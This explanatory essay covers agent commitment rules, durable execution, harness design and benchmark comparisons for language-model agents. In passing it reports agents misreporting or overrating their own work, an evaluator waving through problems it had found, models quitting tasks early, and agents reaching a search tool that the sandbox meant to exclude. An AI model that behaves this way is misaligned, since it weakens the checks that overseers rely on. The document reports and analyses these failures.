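The last step of the cycle depends on a rule for giving up intentions. *Modeling Rational Agents within a BDI-Architecture* (Rao and Georgeff, 1991) defines three of these rules in a logic of belief, goals and time. In the table, φ is the outcome the agent intends, which for the purchasing agent is that the usual supplier delivers 400 bearings at an approved price. The agent orders the bearings at $4.00 each, and a week later the supplier raises the price to $4.40.

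| Commitment | The agent keeps the intention until | After the price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Blind | it believes φ | It keeps pursuing this delivery, even if the manager refuses the new price and the supplier cancels |
| Single-minded | it believes φ, or no longer believes φ is possible | It asks the manager to approve $4.40, and looks elsewhere if the manager refuses and the supplier won't lower the price |
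| Open-minded | it believes φ, or φ is no longer among its goals | It does the same, but also stops if the manager decides that the factory no longer needs the bearings |

The open-minded agent also gives up impossible plans, because in this logic an agent can have a goal only if it believes the goal is achievable. The single-minded agent may keep buying bearings that nobody wants, as long as someone can still deliver them.

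Rao and Georgeff also describe an agent that is open-minded about ends and single-minded about means, which suits purchasing well. Such an agent would stop buying bearings if the manager changed the goal, but otherwise it would keep to its chosen supplier for as long as that supplier could deliver. OASIS, the air-traffic system at Sydney, used single-minded commitment for its landing sequence. It kept a sequence until all the aircraft had landed or it no longer believed that the next one could arrive on time. It did not recalculate when the wind changed if every aircraft could still meet its slot.

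Rao and Georgeff assume that no agent keeps an intention forever. A blindly committed agent gives up an intention only when it believes it has succeeded, so their logic yields the odd theorem that such an agent will always come to believe this. If a supplier is bankrupt, an agent whose beliefs are true can't both be blindly committed and eventually give up its intention. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect blind commitment to work, and in a real program the agent would go on waiting.

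None of the three rules helps if a rival supplier offers the same bearings for $3.00. The original delivery is still possible and still wanted, so the rules give the agent no reason to drop it. To notice a much better option, the agent needs something like Bratman's filter override.

Cariani distinguishes reconsidering a plan, which reopens the decision, from revising it, which makes the agent's other plans fit the new decision. If the purchasing agent switches suppliers, for example, it has to cancel the old purchase order and change the delivery date in the factory's schedule, or two shipments may arrive.

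### The Tileworld experiment

Pollack and Ringuette (1990), in *Introducing the Tileworld*, built a simulation for testing strategies like these. A robot moves around a grid and earns points by pushing tiles into holes, while new holes appear at random. The researchers could adjust both the robot and its world, and expected the best strategy to depend on the world.

David Kinny and Michael Georgeff tested this in 1991, in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, with a simpler version in which the agent fills a hole just by reaching it. A bold agent kept to its plan until it had finished. A cautious agent reconsidered at every clock tick, and an intermediate agent after a fixed number of ticks. As Cariani summarises the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

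Kinny and Georgeff also varied the time that planning took, which delays a cautious agent more than a bold one. Suppose a hole is 10 steps away, each step takes one tick, and each round of planning takes p ticks. The bold agent plans once and arrives after 10 + p ticks, while the cautious agent plans before every step and arrives after 10 + 10p ticks.

| Planning time p | Bold agent arrives after | Cautious agent arrives after |
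|---|---|---|
| 0 ticks | 10 ticks | 10 ticks |
| 1 tick | 11 ticks | 20 ticks |
| 4 ticks | 14 ticks | 50 ticks |

If planning takes no time, a cautious agent loses nothing by replanning often. If planning takes four ticks and holes last only 30, the cautious agent will always know where the holes are but will never reach the one it is heading for. So a fast-changing world favours caution only when planning is quick enough.

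Cariani objects that a fixed timetable is a crude rule, since what should prompt an agent to reconsider is a change that matters, not the passing of time. Pollack and Ringuette had used a rule closer to this. Their agent considered a new hole if

points for the new hole − points for the current hole > v

where v is a threshold that the designer sets. With v = 20, an agent on its way to a 50-point hole would ignore one worth 60 and stop to consider one worth 80. But points aren't always the right measure. If the agent needs only 10 more points to reach a target, a small hole nearby may be better than a large one far away.

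Cariani proposes that an agent should reconsider when a conflicting option looks good enough on some dimension that it can check with almost no effort. Comparing how desirable the two options are overall would take nearly as much work as deliberating, which the rule is supposed to avoid. The purchasing agent could compare suppliers in full only when a new quote is at least 10% cheaper or promises delivery a week sooner. Some of those quotes will come from unreliable suppliers, but the full comparison can reject them.

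### Surviving a crash

A language-model agent that runs for weeks has to keep its plan through crashes and software updates as well as changes in the world. Durable execution handles the crashes. As *Long-horizon agents and durable execution* describes the method, the software records the result of each step that interacts with the outside world. For the purchasing agent, it works as follows:

1. The agent asks for a quote, and the software records the reply of $4.00.
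2. The manager approves the price, and the software records the approval.
3. The process crashes.
4. A new process loads the record and runs the program again from the beginning. When the program reaches the request for a quote, the software supplies the recorded reply and doesn't contact the supplier. It does the same with the approval.
5. The program reaches a step with no recorded result, placing the order, and carries it out for real.

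The record must include the language model's responses, because the model might respond differently if the program called it again. *Introducing Azure Durable Task for Pydantic AI agents* (tamirdresher, 2026) describes a Microsoft product that records both model responses and tool results, which also avoids paying for the same model calls twice.

The method records a step only after performing it, so a crash in between can cause the step to be repeated. Suppose the supplier accepts the order, but the process crashes before the software saves the confirmation. The new process finds no record of an order, so it places another. In a companion announcement, *Introducing Azure Durable Task for LangGraph agents*, tamirdresher (2026) warns that steps run at least once, not exactly once.

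The usual remedy is an idempotency key, an identifier that stays the same when the program repeats a request. If both orders carry the same key, the supplier's system can recognise the second as a repeat and ignore it. This works only if that system checks the keys. A supplier that takes orders by email probably doesn't, so the agent should look for an existing order before it tries again.

Replaying the history can also become a burden when an agent has made many calls over several days. Abdelrahman (2026) built an alternative, described in *Durable execution without history replay*, that saves the program's current position and resumes from there. However, the agent can't tell from the saved position whether the supplier received an order just before the crash.

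### A plan can survive and still be wrong

Suppose the manager approves a price of $4.00, then the process crashes and restarts 10 days later. The replay correctly restores the $4.00 quote and its approval. If the supplier has since raised the price to $4.40, the agent will still place an order based on the old quote. The software has worked as designed, because it is meant to restore the program's saved information, not to check whether that information is still true.

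In Rao and Georgeff's terms, durable execution preserves an intention but does not specify when to drop it. An agent that relied on durable execution alone would behave much like a blindly committed one. *Agent Loops Need Checkpoints, Not Just Context* (2026) recommends that an agent resuming after some time check the world again before taking any action with outside effects. The purchasing agent should therefore confirm the price, the approval and the need for bearings before it orders. The same check makes sense after a long wait, even without a crash.

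Language models can also abandon a plan too easily, for instance by ending a task early as their context fills. An agent therefore needs a safeguard against this, as well as a way to drop a bad plan.

Nowaczyk (2025), in *Architectures for Building Agentic AI*, translates the older ideas into parts of a modern harness. Beliefs correspond to the agent's memory and its record of the world, desires to its goals and constraints, and intentions to its active plans and queued tool calls. Three mechanisms then manage commitment:

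- An adoption filter decides when a proposal becomes an intention. The purchasing agent could adopt a purchase only after the manager approves the price and the supplier confirms that it has stock.
- An execution monitor checks whether conditions still support the plan. It could compare each message from the supplier with the approved price and delivery date.
- A reconsideration policy determines which signals make the agent plan again, and how often. It could ignore a delay of one day but reopen the decision if the bearings would arrive after the shelves were empty.

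These mechanisms handle the price rise well. The monitor detects that $4.40 doesn't match the approved $4.00 and pauses the purchase. Under the policy, the agent then asks the manager about the new price. If the manager refuses, the agent drops the plan and asks other suppliers.

The best reconsideration policy may differ from the one that suited Tileworld. An agent that waits three weeks for a delivery has plenty of time to think, and a few extra model calls cost little compared with a large order. But a model may answer the same question differently on two occasions, so if the purchasing agent compares two nearly equal suppliers every morning, it may switch back and forth for no good reason and pay cancellation fees each time. For such an agent, the main benefit of stability is avoiding the cost of changing plans.

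### Is this a reinvention?

Botti argues that people who build "agentic AI" risk reinventing decades of work on agents, including ways to structure a single agent and methods for negotiation, coordination and trust. The problems in this section support that view. When a supplier raises the price after an order, a program from 1991 and a language-model agent from 2026 face the same kind of decision. An engineer who knows about single-minded commitment can ask straight away what would make the agent stop, a question that is easy to overlook when the software is good at keeping the agent going.

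Agiollo and Omicini (2025), in *Integrating Machine Learning into Belief-Desire-Intention Agents*, adopt the term "eliminativism" for the tendency to treat concepts such as belief and intention as unnecessary once a powerful model can produce the behaviour directly. They accept that this may be harmless in simple systems with few agents, but argue that it weakens the engineering of larger ones. If an agent's plan exists only within a long conversation, ordinary code cannot monitor or cancel it as a separate intention.

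Language models probably also change the problem. Programmers wrote the plans for most belief-desire-intention systems in advance, so they could attach conditions to each one. A language model may write a plan that nobody anticipated, such as borrowing bearings from a sister factory, and a person or a program then has to work out which changes would make that plan fail.

Beliefs are also harder to manage. If a classic program replaces a stored price of $4.00 with $4.40, every later step uses the new price. Bădică and colleagues agree with Botti that "agentic AI" is largely a new label, but they stress that a language model has no comparable way to revise what it has learned. The harness can update its own record, but the old price may still appear in an earlier email or a summary, and the model may use it.

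The older rules also assume that the agent can tell when their conditions hold. Under single-minded commitment, the agent needs a belief about whether the supplier can still deliver. A classic program would look this up among its stored facts and miss warnings its programmers had not anticipated. A language model can recognise that a message such as "we are reviewing our order commitments" may mean trouble, but it can also misread a harmless message or believe a false one.

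The reinvention claim therefore seems right about the rules for keeping and dropping plans, which engineers can put into a harness today with little change. It is less convincing about the judgements those rules depend on. A classic program based them on a narrow set of facts that engineers could inspect, whereas a language model bases them on almost any text and may get them wrong in ways that are hard to predict.

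## The software around the model

Rules for keeping or dropping a plan affect a language-model agent only when a program, called the harness, applies them. The harness also determines what the model reads, which of its proposed actions are carried out, and when a run ends. Two agents built on the same model can therefore perform very differently, which raises the question of how much of an agent's competence lies outside the model.

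### The parts of a harness

*MedicalHarness* (2026), a comparison of harnesses on medical tasks, defines a harness as three procedures. One selects the context the model sees, one executes the model's response and updates the state of the task, and one determines when to stop.

An engineer has to build more than the three things in the definition. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent systems, divides the work into observation, context, control, action, stored state, and verification with governance. In practice, most harnesses have seven recognisable parts.

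The control loop keeps the run going from one step to the next and handles a model that stops too soon. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (Rodionov, 2026) describes a very small one, a script that runs OpenAI's coding agent Codex on puzzles and computer tasks but contains no knowledge of how to solve them. If Codex stops before the task is over, the script resumes the conversation with a reminder of the goal. If Codex then stops without having taken any action, the script adds a second reminder, and if that also produces no action, the script exits.

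Each tool has a description, which the model reads, and code, which the harness runs. Descriptions take up room in the context window, the limited amount of text a model can process at once. *ReCreate* (Hao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) saves room by keeping each tool in its own folder. The context window holds only the tool's name and a short description, and the model opens the full instructions when it needs them. A purchasing agent could then have access to 50 suppliers' ordering systems but read the full instructions for only one.

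Context management deals with conversations that outgrow the context window. The harness can truncate the conversation by discarding the oldest messages, or compact it by replacing them with a summary. It can also reset by starting a fresh session with a handoff note from the old one. In a three-week purchase, truncation might discard the manager's approval. A summary or handoff note might record the approval but omit the price.

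Memory files keep information outside the conversation, so it survives the end of a session. They may hold standing instructions, notes on progress or facts about past suppliers. The harness loads some of them every time and leaves the model to look up the rest.

The software around a model can check its work before accepting it. Hao and colleagues found that agents repairing software often submitted an empty set of changes because they had saved their work incorrectly just beforehand. Adding a step that displayed the changes before submission raised one agent's success rate by more than 2%.

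Permissions limit what the tools can reach, and they have to cover every route to a resource. Rodionov ran Codex in a sealed container, restricted its network connections and switched off its web search. A second search tool remained available through a different server, and agents tried to use it in 15 of 8,424 task runs. Rodionov excluded the five batches of results in which this happened.

The stopping rule determines when a run ends. In Rodionov's tests on command-line tasks, a run ended when the agent called a "finish" action or ran out of time, and a separate program then checked whether the agent had succeeded. A purchasing agent also needs a separate check, because the model can report that the bearings have arrived when they haven't.

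### A million lines and no hand-written code

An OpenAI experiment shows how much work these parts can take. Lopopolo reported in February 2026 that a team had set out to build a software product without writing any code by hand. Codex wrote everything, including the tests, documentation and tools for managing the project. Three engineers began work in late August 2025, and the team later grew to seven. After five months the product had about a million lines of code, around 1,500 merged changes and hundreds of users inside the company. The team estimates that writing the code by hand would have taken ten times as long.

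Progress was slow at first because Codex lacked the tools and structure it needed to work toward high-level goals. The team first tried to guide it with a single large instruction file, but the file took up space that the task and the relevant code needed, and it marked so many rules as important that Codex could not identify the ones that mattered. The rules also went out of date, and the file was hard to check for errors automatically.

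The team replaced the manual with a map of roughly 100 lines that points to a folder of more detailed documents. Codex reads the map at the start of every task and opens only the documents it needs, much as Hao and colleagues' agents open their tool folders. Automatic checks test whether the documents are current and correctly linked, and a separate agent regularly looks for descriptions that no longer match the code. Everything the agents need has to be in that project folder. If the engineers settle a design question in a chat thread, Codex can't use the decision until someone adds it to the folder.

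Written guidance wasn't enough to keep the code consistent, so the team wrote programs to enforce its most important rules. Each area of the product has a fixed series of layers, from data types to the user interface, and code in one layer may depend on other layers in only one direction. A linter, a program that checks code against rules, rejects any code that breaks this one. The team included instructions for fixing the problem in the linters' error messages, so the instructions enter the model's context when a check fails and take up no space there the rest of the time.

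Codex also copied patterns in the existing code, including bad ones. At first the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up. Then they wrote down principles and had agents scan for code that violated them and propose fixes, most of which a person could review in under a minute. People didn't have to review ordinary changes either, because the team had moved nearly all review to other agents.

This is good evidence that a few engineers can direct agents to produce a large working product, but much weaker evidence of the product's quality. Lines of code and merged changes measure only output, and Lopopolo gives no figures for defects. Birgitta Böckeler, an engineer at the consultancy Thoughtworks, notes in the commentary *Harness Engineering* that OpenAI has an interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also finds that the team's measures mostly protect the code's internal structure,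 and that the account doesn't explain how the team verified that the product behaved correctly. Lopopolo does describe agents that start the application, reproduce a bug and record videos of the failure and the repair, but in those cases agents are checking agents' work.

Böckeler suspects that the team gained reliability by giving up flexibility, since the rigid layers rule out many designs that would also have worked. She doubts that adding such a harness to an old and irregular codebase would always be worth the effort. The team is unsure how coherent the code will stay over the long term, where human judgement adds the most, and how the system will change as models improve.

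### Planner, generator and evaluator

In March 2026 Anthropic published an engineer's account of a harness for building whole applications. The harness addressed two failures. The first was that models lost coherence on long tasks as their context filled. Some also wrapped up early when they seemed to be nearing the limit, which the post calls "context anxiety". In an earlier harness built on Claude Sonnet 4.5, compaction had not stopped this, so the engineers reset the context instead.

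The second failure was that agents overrated their own work. When the engineer had them judge it, they tended to praise it confidently even when a person could see that it was mediocre. This was worst for matters of taste such as visual design, where no test gives a definite answer, but agents also showed poor judgement on tasks whose results a program could check.

The new harness divided the work among three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full specification. A generator then built the application one feature at a time, in stages called sprints. An evaluator clicked through the running application as a user would and examined its database. If the work fell below a threshold on any criterion, the sprint failed and the generator received a list of the problems.

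Before each sprint, the generator and evaluator agreed on what "done" would mean. The generator proposed what it would build and how to test it, and the evaluator reviewed the proposal until both accepted it. The agreement for one sprint, on a level editor, had 27 criteria. Agreeing in advance gives the evaluator definite criteria to test against and prevents the generator from adjusting the standard to fit what it built.

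The evaluator was also too lenient. In early runs it found real problems, then dismissed them as unimportant and approved the work. The engineer read its logs for judgements that seemed wrong and rewrote its instructions, and needed several rounds before the grading was reasonable. A separate evaluator did not remove the bias by itself, but according to the post, it is far easier to make one sceptical than to make a generator critical of its own work. OpenAI's team, whose agents review one another's changes, could have the same problem unless someone has tuned the reviewers in a similar way.

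The engineer asked the harness and a single agent, both using Claude Opus 4.5, to build a program for making retro video games. The single agent's program looked plausible at first, but its characters didn't respond to the controls, so the games were unplayable. The harness cost over 20 times as much. Its program was more polished and the games worked, although the physics was rough and one level had a wall too high to jump.

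The comparison covers one request, and the person who judged the results had built the harness. It also doesn't show what a single agent could have done with 20 times the money, for instance by making several attempts or continuing to test and repair its first one. Part of the benefit may come from the instructions rather than the division of labour. In a related experiment on web design, the generator and evaluator received the same written criteria, and the first designs, made before the evaluator had commented, were noticeably better than those made without the criteria.

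### What better models made unnecessary

According to the post, every component of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model can't do alone, and these assumptions go out of date. The engineer began this work with Opus 4.5, a stronger model than the Sonnet 4.5 used in the earlier harness, and Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while the work was under way. Each new model let the engineer simplify the harness.

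| Component | Why the engineers used it | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Context resets | Sonnet 4.5 wrapped up early as its context filled | Removed with Opus 4.5, which largely lacked the habit |
| Sprints | Earlier models needed the work in small pieces | Removed with Opus 4.6, which built coherently for over two hours |
| Evaluation after each sprint | The generator missed bugs in its own work | Moved to the end of the build with Opus 4.6 |
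| Planner | The generator started without a plan and built too little | Kept |

The engineer first tried to simplify the software by removing many parts at once. Performance fell, and it was hard to tell which missing part was responsible, so the engineer started again and removed one part at a time. This still left some doubt, because the model changed during the process. The post doesn't describe a run of Opus 4.5 with only the sprints removed, so the sprints may have been less necessary than they seemed.

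With Opus 4.6, the evaluator became unnecessary for work the generator could already do reliably, but it still helped with harder parts. A test run built a music production program in about four hours for $124. The evaluator found that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the record button changed appearance but recorded no sound. Whether an evaluator is worth paying for therefore depends on how difficult the task is for the model in use.

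### One older model in five harnesses

Neither engineering report isolates the effect of the harness. Hao and colleagues come closer by comparing five leading open-source coding agents that all ran on GPT-4o, a model from 2024, but differed in their prompts, workflows and tools. Each agent attempted the same 300 software issues from a standard benchmark of real bugs and feature requests.

The best agent solved 147 issues, and the other four solved between 102 and 119. Together the five solved 184, but only 52 were solved by all five. Hao and colleagues conclude that the same model could solve 37 issues in other harnesses that it did not solve in the best one.

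That conclusion probably overstates the harnesses' effect, because a model can fail at an issue on one run and solve it on the next. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of solving an issue. In five runs with the same harness, it would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of solving the issue at least once, but only a 3% chance of solving it every time. Five copies of the best agent would therefore also have solved more than 147 issues between them. The researchers would have needed to run each agent several times to find out how many of the 37 depended on the harness.

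The gap between 102 and 147 is better evidence. It is a difference of 15 percentage points on the same issues with the same model, which is probably too large to be due to chance.

Hao and colleagues' main experiment suggests where such differences can come from. They had a strong model, Claude Opus 4.5, study the record of a weaker model, GPT-5-mini, attempting a few tasks and then rewrite the weaker model's instructions, tools and memory. Across 13 benchmarks, GPT-5-mini scored an average of 66.2 with the rewritten harness and 60.6 with the best rival method. When GPT-5-mini rewrote its own harness, the result failed to beat harnesses designed by people in most of the areas tested. Some of the competence of the better system was therefore in the harness, but Claude Opus 4.5 had put it there.

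### General-purpose and specialised harnesses

In an October 2026 study, Rodionov examined whether an agent with a general-purpose harness can match an agent built for a particular kind of task. The main test was ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games whose rules the player has to discover. Scores depend on how many levels the player completes and how few actions it needs compared with people.

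The general agent used the small control script described above. The first variation changed only one instruction, telling Codex to stop and report when it met a problem or was unsure, instead of continuing until it had finished. No person read the reports. The script replied with a reminder of the goal, a suggestion to reread the task description if necessary, and an instruction to continue.

In a second variation, the script also decided when to restart a lost game. The task description already explained when to restart, but Codex was now told not to do it. The specialised agent went further, organising its records by level and attempt and requiring Codex to keep a written account of how each game worked, but it supplied no extra rules or solutions. The table gives average scores on the 25 public games, with the amount of reasoning the model used in brackets.

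| Model | General agent | Stop and report | Scripted restarts added | Specialised agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 (high) | 27.6 | 34.9 | 45.9 | 53.2 |
| GPT-5.5 (extra high) | 50.5 | 52.4 | 61.4 | 71.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (extra high) | 70.8 | 77.3 | 84.6 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol (maximum) | 89.6 | 91.0 | 93.3 | 97.9 |

Each step toward specialisation raised the score in every row. At the extra-high setting, moving GPT-5.5 from the general harness to the specialised one added 20.7 points. Keeping the general harness and replacing GPT-5.5 with GPT-5.6 Sol added about as much, 20.4 points.

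The specialised agent's lead over the general one shrank from 25.6 points in the first row to 8.3 in the last. The general agent was only 10.4 points short of a perfect score in the last row, so the lead had little room to be larger, and its shrinking does not by itself show that the model had taken over the harness's work. As a share of the points the general agent missed, the specialised harness became more useful, recovering about 35% of them in the first row and 79% in the last. Which measure is better depends on the purpose. An engineer who can tolerate some failures may no longer need the specialised harness, while one who needs nearly perfect results may value it more than before.

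In each row, agents with higher scores also cost more on average. With GPT-5.5 at the high setting, the specialised agent spent nearly seven times as much on computation as the general one, but with GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum it spent only 1.7 times as much. Rodionov points out that the experiment can't show how much of the gains came from better procedures and how much from more thinking. A successful agent also costs more because it reaches more levels and so has more to do.

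The results on other tasks were less consistent. The instruction to stop and report also improved scores in seven of eight comparisons on a set of mazes, but on command-line tasks the changes ranged from a loss of 1.5 points to a gain of 2.3. GPT-5.5 did worse at every setting tested when it was given seven tutorial mazes before the real one. Adding information to a harness can therefore make an agent perform worse, as OpenAI's team found with its long manual.

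### The same model at 70.3% and 100%

ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark, lists OpenAI's GPT-6.2 at 100% in its *Results* for November 2026. GPT-6.2 Astra achieved that score with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. It scored 70.3% on the standard setup, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

The two harnesses differ mainly in what the model can remember. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, an account of the previous version, explains that the standard harness carries forward only the notes the model saves. The adapted harness also preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations. Neither harness explains the games to the model. GPT-6 Astra's results at three of its six reasoning settings show how much the difference in memory matters.

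| Reasoning setting | Standard harness | Adapted harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7%, $26,098 | 98.6%, $17,332 |
| High | 54.8%, $40,705 | 99.9%, $18,817 |
| Low | 17.5%, $38,166 | 98.0%, $21,298 |

With the standard harness, the score depended heavily on how much the model reasoned, but with the adapted harness it hardly did. The adapted harness was also cheaper at every setting, so its advantage can't come from using more computation, as Rodionov's gains might.

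OpenAI had noticed the problem in July, when GPT-5.6 Sol scored poorly. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's reasoning after each move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and used compaction instead of dropping old messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens.

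Rodionov's agents played the same 25 public games with the same model at its maximum setting, which extends the comparison to four harnesses:

| Harness for GPT-5.6 Sol | Score on the public games |
|---|---|
| Official harness | 13.3% |
| Retained reasoning and compaction | 38.3% |
| Rodionov's general agent | 89.6% |
| Rodionov's specialised agent | 97.9% |

These figures come from two separate studies that may have used different limits on play, so the exact gaps are uncertain. The biggest improvement came with Codex, which can write and run its own programs and keep files. Such an agent can write a program to search for a route through a level, so it doesn't have to find one by reasoning alone.

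With OpenAI's settings and with Rodionov's general agent, the model itself worked out the rules and chose the moves, so these figures don't show that most of the competence lies in the harness. OpenAI's settings let the model keep its conclusions, and Codex also let it write and run programs. The official harness had held back abilities the model already had, partly because OpenAI trains its models for conditions in which they keep their earlier reasoning, and the harness did not match those conditions. The specialised harness did contribute its own working procedures, which added another 8.3 points.

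In response to OpenAI's results, ARC Prize told The Decoder that it uses a standard setup, without settings specific to one provider, to make comparisons fair. OpenAI replies that a test without those settings doesn't reflect how people use the models. Both are right, because they want to know different things. ARC Prize has since decided to report both scores, with the harness clearly labelled.

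### Why the comparisons disagree

*The State Of AI Harness Engineering 2026* (Zaninotto, September 2026) covers 246 open-source repositories and 57 publications. Zaninotto highlighted a test of one model in eight harnesses, calling it about the only thing anyone had properly measured. Success rates ranged from 68% to 88%, but the test used 25 tasks, so the best and worst harnesses differed by five tasks, and some of that difference could be due to chance.

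Several larger comparisons appeared between May and October, but their results differ. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) found that changing the harness moved scores by 8.5 to 13 points, while changing the model moved them by 2.5 to 5. On an exam cited in *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026), scores spanned 4.9 points across five harnesses with the same model, but 16.8 points across 12 models in the same harness.

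These results don't contradict each other. The harness will seem to matter more if researchers compare models of similar strength and harnesses that range from crude to sophisticated, while the model will seem to matter more if they compare finished commercial harnesses and models of very different strength. There is therefore no single percentage for how much the harness contributes to an agent's competence in general.

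A harness can also suit one model and not another. Imagine these success rates:

| | Harness X | Harness Y |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 60% | 50% |
| Model B | 50% | 60% |

Both models average 55%, and so do both harnesses, so it may seem that neither choice matters. But the right pairing beats the wrong one by 10 points. Statisticians call this an interaction, and calculate it for each cell as

interaction = score − model average − harness average + overall average

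For model A in harness X, that is 60 − 55 − 55 + 55 = 5 points. *Harness-Bench* (2026) uses this formula in a study of ten models, seven harnesses and 274 tasks.

The effect of a harness can depend heavily on the model. In *Finding the Right Fit* (2026), which covers 66 configurations, Claude beat GPT on a set of command-line tasks when both used the OpenHands harness. GPT won with the three other harnesses that could run either model, by as much as 30 points. *When Agents Fail* (2026) also found that changing the harness could reverse the ranking of models. But in *Beyond Final Scores* (2026), a study of long research tasks, three models kept the same order in three harness settings. The best of each model's three attempts hardly varied with the harness and the average varied somewhat more, so the harness mainly affected how dependable the agents were.

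A model doesn't always perform best in its own developer's harness. *From Evidence to Action* (2026) compared developers' harnesses with a neutral one, Inspect, on 570 cases. DeepSeek's model did 4.4 points better in its own harness and the GLM model did 6.8 points worse in its own, while three other models showed no clear difference. Even where the averages were close, the harness could affect which cases an agent solved. The Qwen model solved 75 cases only in its own harness and 59 only in Inspect. Some of those differences will be due to chance, since each result rested on three runs.

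Comparisons of harnesses are therefore no longer rare, but few can separate the harness's effect from those of chance and cost. A good comparison would keep the tasks, model, context window and time limit fixed, as *MedicalHarness* does, and run every combination several times. It would also report what each run cost, or give every agent the same budget. *What Does a Harness Buy? Tokens, Mostly* notes that earlier work compared harnesses or measured the variation between runs, but not both. It adds repeated runs and consistent prices.

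### Will models absorb their harnesses?

*Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* argues that the harness is what limits agents on long tasks. On this view, a model only produces responses, and the harness closes the loop by returning the results to it, so reliability over a long task is a property of the harness. An agent needs this loop, but it may not need an elaborate one. Rodionov's script does little more than remind Codex to continue, and it scored 89.6% with the strongest model. The same script scored only 27.6% with GPT-5.5 at the high setting, so reliability can't depend on the harness alone.

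The opposite view is that models will learn to do what harnesses do for them. Anthropic's experience supports this, since resets and sprints became unnecessary with successive models. Guo and colleagues describe a trend toward training models in interactive environments, so that the models themselves learn to plan, use tools and recover from errors. *Harness-Bench* also found that, on a separate set of tasks involving images and other media, models with higher scores tended to vary less between harnesses. The correlation was −0.57, but with only seven models it could easily have arisen by chance.

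The parts of a harness serve different purposes, though both views treat it as one thing. Reminders, small work stages and prescribed note-taking compensate for a model's weaknesses. These parts are the most likely to disappear, but some may last longer than expected. In Rodionov's study, the strongest model had all the information it needed to set up the specialised agent's procedures itself, but it did better when the harness imposed them.

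However intelligent a model is, it still needs other parts, such as access to a supplier's system or a record of last month's promises. A better model might write its own tools and organise its own files, as GPT-5.6 Sol did in the puzzle games. It would then need less help from engineers, but the tools and files would still exist outside the model.

Permissions and independent checks are the least likely to be absorbed into the model. Even if the purchasing agent becomes so reliable that it never tries to place an unapproved order, the manager may still want the code that blocks such orders, in case the model is wrong or someone deceives it. An evaluator's advice becomes less useful as the generator improves, but its separate judgement loses value more slowly because agents tend to rate their own work generously.

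Anthropic's engineer expects the range of useful harnesses to shift rather than shrink, since better models make it worth attempting tasks previously out of reach. That is plausible, but the evidence so far is mainly one company's experience with a few successive models. A stronger test would remove a harness's components one at a time, across several model generations, and give every version the same budget and enough runs to rule out chance. Rodionov's study comes closest, with two generations and three runs for most combinations, but it did not equalise the agents' budgets.

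## Testing whether a system pursues a goal

Comparisons of harnesses measure how often agents succeed, but success is weak evidence that a system was pursuing a goal. A fixed ordering rule can keep a factory stocked without representing why stock matters, and an agent that is pursuing a goal can fail because it lacks skill. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to test goal-directedness, meaning how far pursuing a particular goal explains what a system does.

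### The intentional stance and its weak point

Most of these tests build on Dennett's distinction between three ways to predict a system. Under the physical stance, an observer applies the laws of physics to the system's parts. Under the design stance, the observer assumes the system works as its builders intended. Under the intentional stance, the observer treats the system as a rational agent, works out what beliefs and goals it should have, and predicts that it will do whatever serves those goals. Dennett holds that we are justified in ascribing goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

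*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares a falling stone, a thermostat and AlphaGo. Newton's laws explain why the stone's path is a parabola, but saying that it "wants" to reach the ground doesn't. The paper considers the thermostat a borderline case, while AlphaGo, like a chess engine, is much easier to describe by its goal than by its workings.

The intentional stance works well on AlphaGo because everyone already knows what a Go player is trying to do. An observer of an unfamiliar neural network has no such knowledge, and almost any behaviour maximises some utility function. Suppose a purchasing agent emails the same supplier every morning. It might be seeking a lower price, checking on a late order or repeating a habit from its training. All three explanations predict another email tomorrow. To choose between them, the observer needs a list of likely goals and a situation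 in which those goals would lead to different actions.

### A thermostat in different frames

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that measuring a system's agency requires first making several choices, together called a reference frame. The paper starts from a common account in which an agent has four properties: a boundary, actions that originate inside that boundary, a goal, and behaviour that adapts to inputs in pursuit of that goal. It then argues that each property depends on a choice by the observer.

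The boundary could enclose only the switch and its temperature sensor, or also include the heater and the person who sets the dial. The target temperature is an input if the person is outside the boundary, but the system chooses its own target if the person is inside.

The source of an action depends on which causes the observer includes. Abel and colleagues contrast a bird flapping its wings with a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it, because the energy that moves the wall comes from outside it. A thermostat could resemble either one. In a detailed physical description, cold air bends a metal strip, which closes a switch, so the heating seems to be caused by the room. In a simpler description with only a temperature, a control rule and a heater, the decision to heat comes from the thermostat.

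Goals are the hardest of the four to identify. A broken thermostat that always brings the room to 20° can be described as pursuing 20°, and a rock could be described as having the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. The same problem arises mathematically. If every outcome earns a reward of zero, all actions are equally good, so that reward function is consistent with any behaviour. Observers need a further principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to decide which goals are meaningful.

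Whether the thermostat adapts depends on whether adapting means changing its output or changing its rule. It heats at 18° and stops at 22°, so its output changes with the room's temperature, but it follows the same rule every time.

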